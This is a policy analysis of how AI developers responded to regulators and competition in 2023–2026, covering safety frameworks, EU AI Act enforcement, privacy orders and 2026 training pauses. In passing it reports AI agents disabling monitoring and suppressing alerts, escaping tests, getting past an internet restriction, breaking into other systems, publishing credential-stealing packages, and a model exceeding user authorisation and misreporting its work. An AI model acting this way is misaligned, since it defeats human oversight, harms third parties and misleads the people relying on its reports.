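Legal duties have clearly influenced when companies publish, judging by the dates of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents. They also apply to companies that are slow to keep promises. xAI faced no consequences for being six months late with its framework in 2025, but a large developer that publishes no framework today risks a penalty.

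The effect on the documents' content looks much smaller. Twelve companies had written safety frameworks before any American law required one. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a reasonable case for this kind of law, but making a voluntary promise a legal duty adds little information if the company can comply with a less detailed document.

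The Hugging Face attack allows a rough comparison of voluntary and legally required disclosure, because OpenAI disclosed it to the public and reported it to the EU's AI Office. LawAI contrasts the report to the AI Office with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. But it is unclear whether EU law required that report. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, damage to critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice that OpenAI signed also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding and the Code is voluntary. The report is therefore partly evidence that promises can lead to disclosure.

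OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but not an earlier incident, though the same rules applied to both. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI may have read its reporting duty narrowly, or it may have reported the Hugging Face attack because it couldn't keep that one quiet.

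Anthropic's share prospectus was the most informative disclosure by any developer in 2026. It was made under securities law rather than AI safety law, and investors can sue if a prospectus omits something important. This suggests that the consequences of breaching a duty, and the number of people who can enforce it, matter more than whether the duty is legal or voluntary.

These findings come from a handful of companies in one unusual year. The Hugging Face attack, the share sale and the new laws all encouraged disclosure at about the same time. To separate their effects, researchers could score the same developers on the items used in 2024 and 2025, and compare the facts that SB 53 requires with those it doesn't. If only the required facts had become more available, the law would be the likely cause.

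### What published documents cannot show

Nobody has shown that companies with high safety scores have fewer accidents, which is what a reader would want the scores to predict. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study, and its safety grade rose twice in the following year, but in 2026 its agents broke into other organisations' systems. One case can't prove that the scores are useless, and a developer that looks for incidents will find more of them than one that doesn't.

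A document can describe a safeguard accurately without showing whether it works. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Before anyone discovered this, even a careful audit of the company's published policies would have recorded that monitoring was in place.

Documents also don't show the pressure on the people who write them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in, but a reader can't check this from the published result, because a finding that a model is safe looks the same whether or not pressure influenced it.

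An outside auditor with access to records and staff could check some of this, but only against the standard the audit uses. If that standard is the company's own framework and the framework is vague, the audit is easy to pass. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework for this reason. LawAI would go further and let California compel testimony, order a developer to investigate specific questions, and use outside experts to help examine the systems involved.

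## What developers did when particular regulators acted

Outsiders can compare a product before and after a regulator acts against it, which they can't do with a company's internal decisions. The comparison is only a rough measure of the regulator's effect, because bad publicity and other regulators usually put pressure on the company at the same time. Most of the cases below come from privacy, competition or online-safety law, because regulators have barely begun to enforce AI safety law.

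### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) pointed out that the order did not ban ChatGPT itself. But a chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so OpenAI could hardly obey the order and keep the service open in Italy. It could have kept the service open and contested the order, at the risk of a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of yearly turnover. Instead, Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, The Decoder (2023) reports.

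On 12 April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, which Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the main ones. It restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after withdrawing it and 16 days after seeing the list. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) went through the changes:

| Demand | What OpenAI had done by 28 April |
|---|---|
| Explain how ChatGPT uses personal data, before people sign up | Put the information on its website and on a welcome screen for Italian users |
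| Stop treating the contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Relied on "legitimate interests" instead, which gives people a right to object |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training | Added an online form, and a setting that keeps European users' conversations out of training |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or erase them if correction is impossible | Told people to ask for deletion, because it might be unable to make corrections |
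| Ask for users' ages and keep minors out | Asked users to confirm that they were over 13 and, if under 18, had a parent's consent |

The authority accepted less than it had asked for on age, since OpenAI admitted users aged 13 to 17 who said they had a parent's consent. But the changes match the list so closely that the order probably caused most of them. OpenAI last updated its privacy notice the day before the service returned. The effects also went beyond Italy, because OpenAI gave some of the new information to users outside Europe, according to ANSA (2023).

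Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits regulators with changes that it says OpenAI would never have made voluntarily. That is hard to know, because authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany were also opening investigations that spring, and OpenAI might have added some privacy controls anyway to win business customers.

All of these changes cost OpenAI little because it only had to add web pages, forms and settings, without retraining its model or taking it off the market elsewhere. Lewis Silkin noted that it was still unclear whether the company had lawfully collected the data it had already used for training.

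Two further demands fell due after the service could return. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and have a real age-verification system by 30 September. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run the campaign and for lacking age verification. If the authority was right, OpenAI quickly met the conditions for returning to Italy but neglected some of the later ones, as one would expect of an amoral calculator. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned, which would put that revenue at about €0.8 million.

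The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that one of OpenAI's ten objections was enough to decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's privacy authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the court held that Italy should have passed the case to Ireland, as other national authorities had already done.

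A company can influence which regulator it faces by choosing where to set up. Choosing Ireland has saved OpenAI €15 million so far, though the Irish authority can still examine the substance of the case. OpenAI may have chosen Ireland for ordinary reasons, as many American technology companies have.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, responded to the same authority very differently. In January 2025 the Garante asked how its chatbot used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority banned it from processing Italians' data. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in force in March 2026. OpenAI had much more to lose from this kind of order because it was planning to sell to businesses all over Europe, while DeepSeek had no European operation to protect.

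### Launches delayed or withheld in Europe

A developer can also avoid a regulator's demand by keeping a product out of the region. Google opened its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June the Irish Data Protection Commission said that Google had not given it enough information, including an assessment of the privacy risks, and Google postponed a launch planned for that week. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about a month later than planned, with more privacy information and controls, and Google promised to report back to the regulator after three months.

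Meta waited much longer to launch its assistant in Europe. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish regulator, it agreed to pause its plan to train AI on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It also held back the assistant, Meta AI, saying the product would be second-rate without local data. But in March 2025 it launched a text-only version in Europe that it had not trained on European users' data. The data therefore can't have been essential, and holding back the whole assistant was partly Meta's choice. It may also have been a way to put pressure on the regulator.

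Meta resumed the training in May 2025. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta had added clearer notices, an easier way to object, filters on the model's output, and steps to remove identifying details. The regulator caused part of the eleven-month pause by asking a European board of privacy authorities for a formal opinion, which took until December 2024.

In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop X, Elon Musk's social network, from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. X settled within about a month, with a promise that covered only posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the settlement as a permanent end to the practice, but it left X's general practice open to dispute. In April 2025 the regulator opened a new inquiry into Grok's training on European posts.

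Competition law has delayed AI products as well. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open some functions to rivals. The features reached iPhones there in spring 2025, about five months after they launched in the United States. Competition law can also make more AI products available. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival chatbots free access to WhatsApp while it investigated the company, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026).

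Companies often blame such delays on "European regulation" in general. These disputes are poor evidence of how AI safety law would affect launch dates, because none of them was about whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control. They do show that a large developer will accept months without a product in a rich market, at least when the product is a free assistant.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

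The first choice the EU AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models was whether to sign the Code of Practice. The European Commission says that following the Code reduces the paperwork needed to prove compliance. By September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not among them.

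Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. It argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Refusing to sign is legal, but the Commission announced stricter checks on companies that didn't sign, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025).

xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It had already promised a safety framework at Seoul, and the Act would require it to manage the largest risks whether or not it signed, so that chapter probably asked for little that xAI could avoid. The copyright chapter affects how a developer collects training data. xAI called the copyright part an overreach, and its selective signature fits the image of the political citizen. It also fits a company that signs whatever costs it least.

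In July 2026, Meta joined a separate voluntary European code on labelling AI-made content, a few days after Google, as Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports. Meta had been working on such labels since February 2024, so this code required fewer changes from it.

Signing doesn't prove that a company changed its behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already published safety frameworks. The safety chapter requires little of the many smaller signatories, because it matters only for the most advanced models.

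### The first months of AI Act enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce their developers' duties. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the office's approach before then as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

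In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission said more than 30 companies had received one but did not name them. One set of questions covered security, outside testing, and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the other set went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Some of these companies may not have missed a deadline, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

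The leading developers answered the first questions. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests, including how many had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, even an honest developer can't give the AI Office all the information it needs.

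In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies. One likely dispute is whether the Act covers the incidents, since it has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

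There is no public evidence yet that these requests have changed how any developer tests or releases models. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards in the summer, but they began doing so before the first requests arrived, and the incidents alone are enough to explain why.

Signing the Code has not protected either company from scrutiny. No special action against Meta has become public, though the AI Office may be questioning it privately. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches the leading models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Publishing them could reduce the documentation Meta owes the AI Office, but, as with any open model, the reduction would be small if Muse Wonder poses systemic risk.

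In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen blames part of the danger on competition, saying that some companies are under pressure and may release products without testing them enough.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok often complied when X users asked it to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

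X first restricted image editing to paying subscribers (TechCentral.ie, *X takes further steps to defuse Grok scandal*, 2026). On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, partly into whether X assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and in serious cases can ask a court to block the service. Musk dismissed the British response as "any excuse for censorship", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

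Within three days of Ofcom's announcement, X said that it had made two changes:

- The Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* understood that this applied worldwide.
- Users could no longer generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. DW quotes X as saying that it would "geoblock" the function there, meaning that Grok would refuse according to the user's location.

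After the fix, users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear on 15 January, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

Ofcom was only partly responsible for X's quick response. By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or started their own inquiries, as The Express Tribune (2026) reports. The British prime minister was also criticising X in Parliament. X made one of the restrictions depend on local law, even though people were also angry in some countries where such images were legal. This suggests that legal risk, and not only public anger, affected how far X went.

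In July 2026, Meta withdrew a feature that let users make AI images from public Instagram accounts less than a week after launch because of criticism, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amid Criticism, Meta Reins in New AI Tool* (2026). No formal order required Meta to do so.

Ofcom's case was still open in October. Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok and said it would now decide whether X had met its duties on illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* also cites Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when told that they had not consented, so X's quick changes had reduced the problem without eliminating it.

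The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, and had not decided it by early December. Its record under that law gives companies little reason to expect a quick fine. Since 2023 it has opened more than a dozen proceedings and reached 20 preliminary findings of a violation, but it has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined one of them, X, €120 million.

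An EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce existing ones.

### Human-like AI services in China

China's rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to intervene when someone seemed to be growing dependent on it. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest AI developers, would disable custom agents with human-like personalities.

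The companies could have kept these agents and added the safeguards. Withdrawing them was presumably cheaper or less risky, because a provider would have to monitor the huge numbers of custom characters that users can create. Chinese authorities can also remove an app from the market quickly. Unlike OpenAI in Italy, the companies had months of warning, so they could act before anyone ordered them to.

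### What might explain the speed of a response

The table leaves out the decisions to sign or refuse the Code, since no regulator had demanded a signature.

| Episode | Type of law | Response | Time taken | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy | Withdrew, then added notices, opt-outs and an age question | 4 weeks | Investigations elsewhere in Europe |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Privacy | Denied that EU law applied and lost access | No settlement after 14 months | Little European business to protect |
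| Bard in the EU, 2023 | Privacy | Postponed launch and added privacy controls | 1 month | Google was still preparing more languages |
| Meta's training on European posts, 2024 | Privacy | Paused, then resumed with more safeguards | 11 months | The regulator waited for a formal opinion |
| X's training on European posts, 2024 | Privacy | Gave up one set of posts | About 1 month | X could still use other posts |
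| Apple Intelligence in the EU, 2024 | Competition | Delayed launch | 5 months behind the US | The features needed more languages |
| AI Office requests, 2026 | AI safety | Answered questions | No known change after 3 months | Incidents had already led to new safeguards |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Online safety | Blocked some images, partly by country | 3 days for a partial fix | Public anger and action by other governments |
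| Human-like agents in China, 2026 | AI services | Withdrew custom agents | Before the rules took effect | The agents may have been costly to monitor |

OpenAI acted quickly for a country that was bringing it less than €1 million, so local revenue can't explain much of its response. The revenue it could expect from access to the whole EU market is a better explanation, and it also fits DeepSeek's refusal. Neither company has published what it expected to earn, so the amounts at stake are guesses.

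ChatGPT closed in Italy within days of the regulator's order. The fine came 19 months later, and a court struck it down 16 months after that. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon and told the regulator to reassess the case. Managers who have followed these cases would reasonably fear losing access to a market more than being fined. A maximum penalty of 7% of turnover does little to change that if they expect years of appeals.

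Developers were quickest to make simple product changes, adding web pages, filters and settings. Meta's dispute over training data took far longer and affected how it built its models. But regulators also need more time to examine a complicated practice, so a slow outcome doesn't prove that the company resisted.

Publicity may have pushed companies to act quickly. After widespread criticism, X restricted Grok within three days of Ofcom's announcement, and Meta dropped its Instagram feature within a week of launching it. Both steps were also easy, since a company can switch off an image function without damaging the rest of its product.

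These four explanations overlap too much to separate using only nine episodes, several of which involve the same companies. Even if each explanation were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations. The sample is also biased towards responses that somebody noticed. It would miss a developer that quietly dropped a product after a phone call from a regulator, or one that ignored a request without consequences.

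None of these cases involves an expensive, little-publicized safety demand from a regulator that can stop a product at once. The Commission's planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could come close if the Commission orders the companies to change how they test and monitor agents internally. Those changes would cost much more than a privacy notice and would be harder for outsiders to check.

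## Release decisions under competitive pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic made some of their most expensive safety decisions of 2026 without a public order from any regulator. They paused training, withheld a model and delayed work on new ones. Two years earlier, OpenAI staff had complained that managers were rushing safety tests to meet a launch date.

### Hurried tests at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests began. The team testing for catastrophic risks had about a week. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

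The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results, because executives wanted to launch before Google's event. According to the Journal, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's safety report, published in August 2024, rated that risk as medium, and its framework at the time allowed the release of models rated medium. A slower test would therefore probably not have blocked the launch, but nobody could have known that in advance.

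The launch went ahead on schedule despite staff protest. Four days later Jan Leike, who had just resigned as joint head of the team working on how to control future AI systems, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. Some had less than a week to test its o3 model. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

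OpenAI made another poor decision that month that had no obvious connection to a rival. An update to GPT-4o made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote afterwards that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery, its automated tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the update, so it launched it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

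No AI safety law in force at the time set a minimum testing period for any of these launches.

### Clauses about riskier rivals

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, within days of the Financial Times report. It explained that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework sets four conditions. OpenAI must:

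- "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this;
- judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for such a clause is that safeguards achieve less once an alternative without them is available. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack, and 980 of them can already get it from a rival's model. Strict safeguards on a second, equally capable model would then stop only the other 20.

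This reasoning is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can withdraw them. It is weaker when the rival sells access through its own service, because the rival could add safeguards at any time. It hardly applies to loss of control. The risk that a rival's agents might escape doesn't make OpenAI's agents any less likely to escape, so the two risks add up.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI normally blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 60%, OpenAI could drop to 70% and still meet the condition. Only its own judgement of the overall risk could then rule out the change. If every developer had such a clause and used it fully, the others would end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one. Polborn's race model gives a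 similar result, in which the most reckless firm limits how much restraint every firm shows.

Other developers had made similar reservations. Anthropic's October 2024 policy said in a footnote that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that whether the company adopted the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, applied its highest risk level to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. This has much the same effect, because Meta's model would no longer be unique if a rival's model gave the same help.

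Under SB 53, a developer still complies with its own framework if it lowers its safeguards in a way the framework permits. California's attorney general could argue that the company had not met the framework's conditions for doing so, but could not object to the clause that permits this.

### What Anthropic removed from its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded its safety controls. The company removed that requirement in the third version of the policy, published in February 2026, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports. TIME reported that Anthropic still said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

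Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member argued for flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Holden Karnofsky gave another reason for easing the restrictions, which was that the old policy put staff under pressure to find their models harmless.

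In Polborn's model, one careful firm's restraint makes nobody safer, which gives some support to Anthropic's first reason. The 2024 footnote already let the company lower its safeguards in response to a reckless rival, so its earlier promise was less absolute than it sounded.

Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told TIME that without a fixed trigger, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Rivals will also find the new promise hard to rely on, because Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead. A company that overestimates its rivals will conclude that it needn't pause.

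The condition about being ahead may seldom apply. Dario Amodei has since written that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (reported by Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a few months is not a significant lead, the promise usually binds nobody. But the argument that one company's restraint is useless is weakest for a leader, because others hurry to keep up with it. A duty that applies only to the leader therefore makes some sense, provided someone else can tell which company is ahead.

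### Restraint in 2026

Despite competitive pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI held back releases several times in 2026. Their own leaders made each decision, though little is public about who argued for what.

| Decision | Trigger | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | February to June | Probably a large part of a lead of several months |
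| OpenAI pauses a stage of training | The Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra had dangerous cyber abilities | 2 weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | "Significant" costs and research delays, with no figure |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Two incidents involving its models | Several weeks | No figure |
| OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around a limit on internet access | From late September until further security tests | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
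| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in two safety evaluations | No new launch date announced with the decision | The planned October launch |
| Anthropic delays its next large training run | No incident; more time for security and alignment | At least 6 weeks | More than 100 technical staff moved; some lost progress |
| Anthropic makes new models wait before they help build successors | The prospect of AI that improves itself | 14 days per model | Depends on how much the new model speeds up research |

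No law specifically required any of these steps. The closest legal duties were the EU's general requirement to reduce systemic risks and California's requirement that a developer follow its own framework.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed the first pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. For two weeks, the company's latest models intended for release did not undergo reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company stopped its most advanced models from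 running code or using tools with internet access in its research systems, then reviewed each job before letting it resume.

Some of the cost will continue. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company has not said how much revenue or research time it lost.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had acted on its own, though he wanted the whole industry to agree on safety standards. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each type of danger reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither account makes clear whether Jain could have stopped a training run if the people in charge of it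 objected.

OpenAI's own rules left it less choice than Altman's statement suggests. Astra was the first model to trigger the toughest safeguards in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. If OpenAI had trained Astra without those safeguards, it would have risked a lawsuit under SB 53 for breaking its own framework. But the framework did not specify a pause of any length.

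The pause delayed Astra's release only briefly. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The same day, officials told reporters that a limited group would soon get access and that the largest training run had restarted on 28 August.

The September pause covered more of the company's work. After an agent got past a restriction on internet access, OpenAI stopped the training run involved. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own systems to look for further weaknesses (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). It also decided never to resume training that model, so it lost the computing power already used on it.

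In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also complains that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. Without that knowledge, it can easily misjudge how far a pause will set it back against competitors.

A few days later, OpenAI cancelled its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The decision came a day before its annual developer conference. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1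 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In 2024 OpenAI hurried its tests to launch before a rival's conference. In 2026, just before its own conference, it gave up the launch of an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. This looks like a change in priorities, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the agent back, since business customers would dislike both faults even if they cared nothing about catastrophic risk. Withholding a model that customers loved would be clearer evidence of a change.

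### Anthropic's delays

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). This was the company's longest delay of the year, and it began around the time Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

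On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next large pre-training run from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The delay was meant to give the company time to protect its weights better and bring its models' behaviour closer to what it intends. Amodei said it was not a response to any security incident or credible concern about one.

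Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. Rojas also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited the internal use of one model until it had done more tests. Mynavi News (2026), in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, adds that the most sensitive models must now run on groups of chips with tightly restricted access.

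A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead, so it could matter in the race Amodei describes. But Anthropic has not stopped smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The delay also does not affect existing products, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so it lost no sales that quarter. Any lost sales would come later, if the delay pushes back the next model's release.

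The 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before developers use it to help build the next one.

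The cost depends on how much the new model improves on the old one, because researchers can keep using the old one while they wait. If research goes k times as fast with the new model, then

progress lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/k)

If the new model makes research 20% faster (k = 1.2), a 14-day wait delays progress by just over two days and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If the model doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. These speeds are invented, but the formula shows that a short wait delays progress only a little today and would delay it much more if AI starts to speed up its own development sharply. That is also when people would most need the time, and when a company would be most tempted to drop a voluntary rule.

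Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin, and that the company decides what counts as safety research. Independent evaluators working inside the company could help. Amodei has promised them access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, however, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

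### Why they held back

Fear of regulators and courts explains OpenAI's pauses better than Anthropic's November delay. A company that carries on unchanged after its agents have broken into another business is easier to accuse of negligence if they do it again. However, OpenAI announced its first pause before California subpoenaed it and before the EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, before the AI Office questioned it about its agents on 6 November. (Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay that Amodei announced later, which seems likely.) Legal advice from the days before each decision would show how much these fears mattered, but companies almost never release it.

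Anthropic had a strong reason to look responsible in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company published a report in June calling on developers to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed in confidence for the sale. But this motive doesn't fit the timing of the November announcement well. Trading began on 19 November, and Amodei publicised the delay 11 days later, when the company had already sold its shares. Before the sale, Anthropic had listed the delay among the risks in its prospectus, alongside a warning that safety measures could slow it down compared with its rivals and reduce its revenue.

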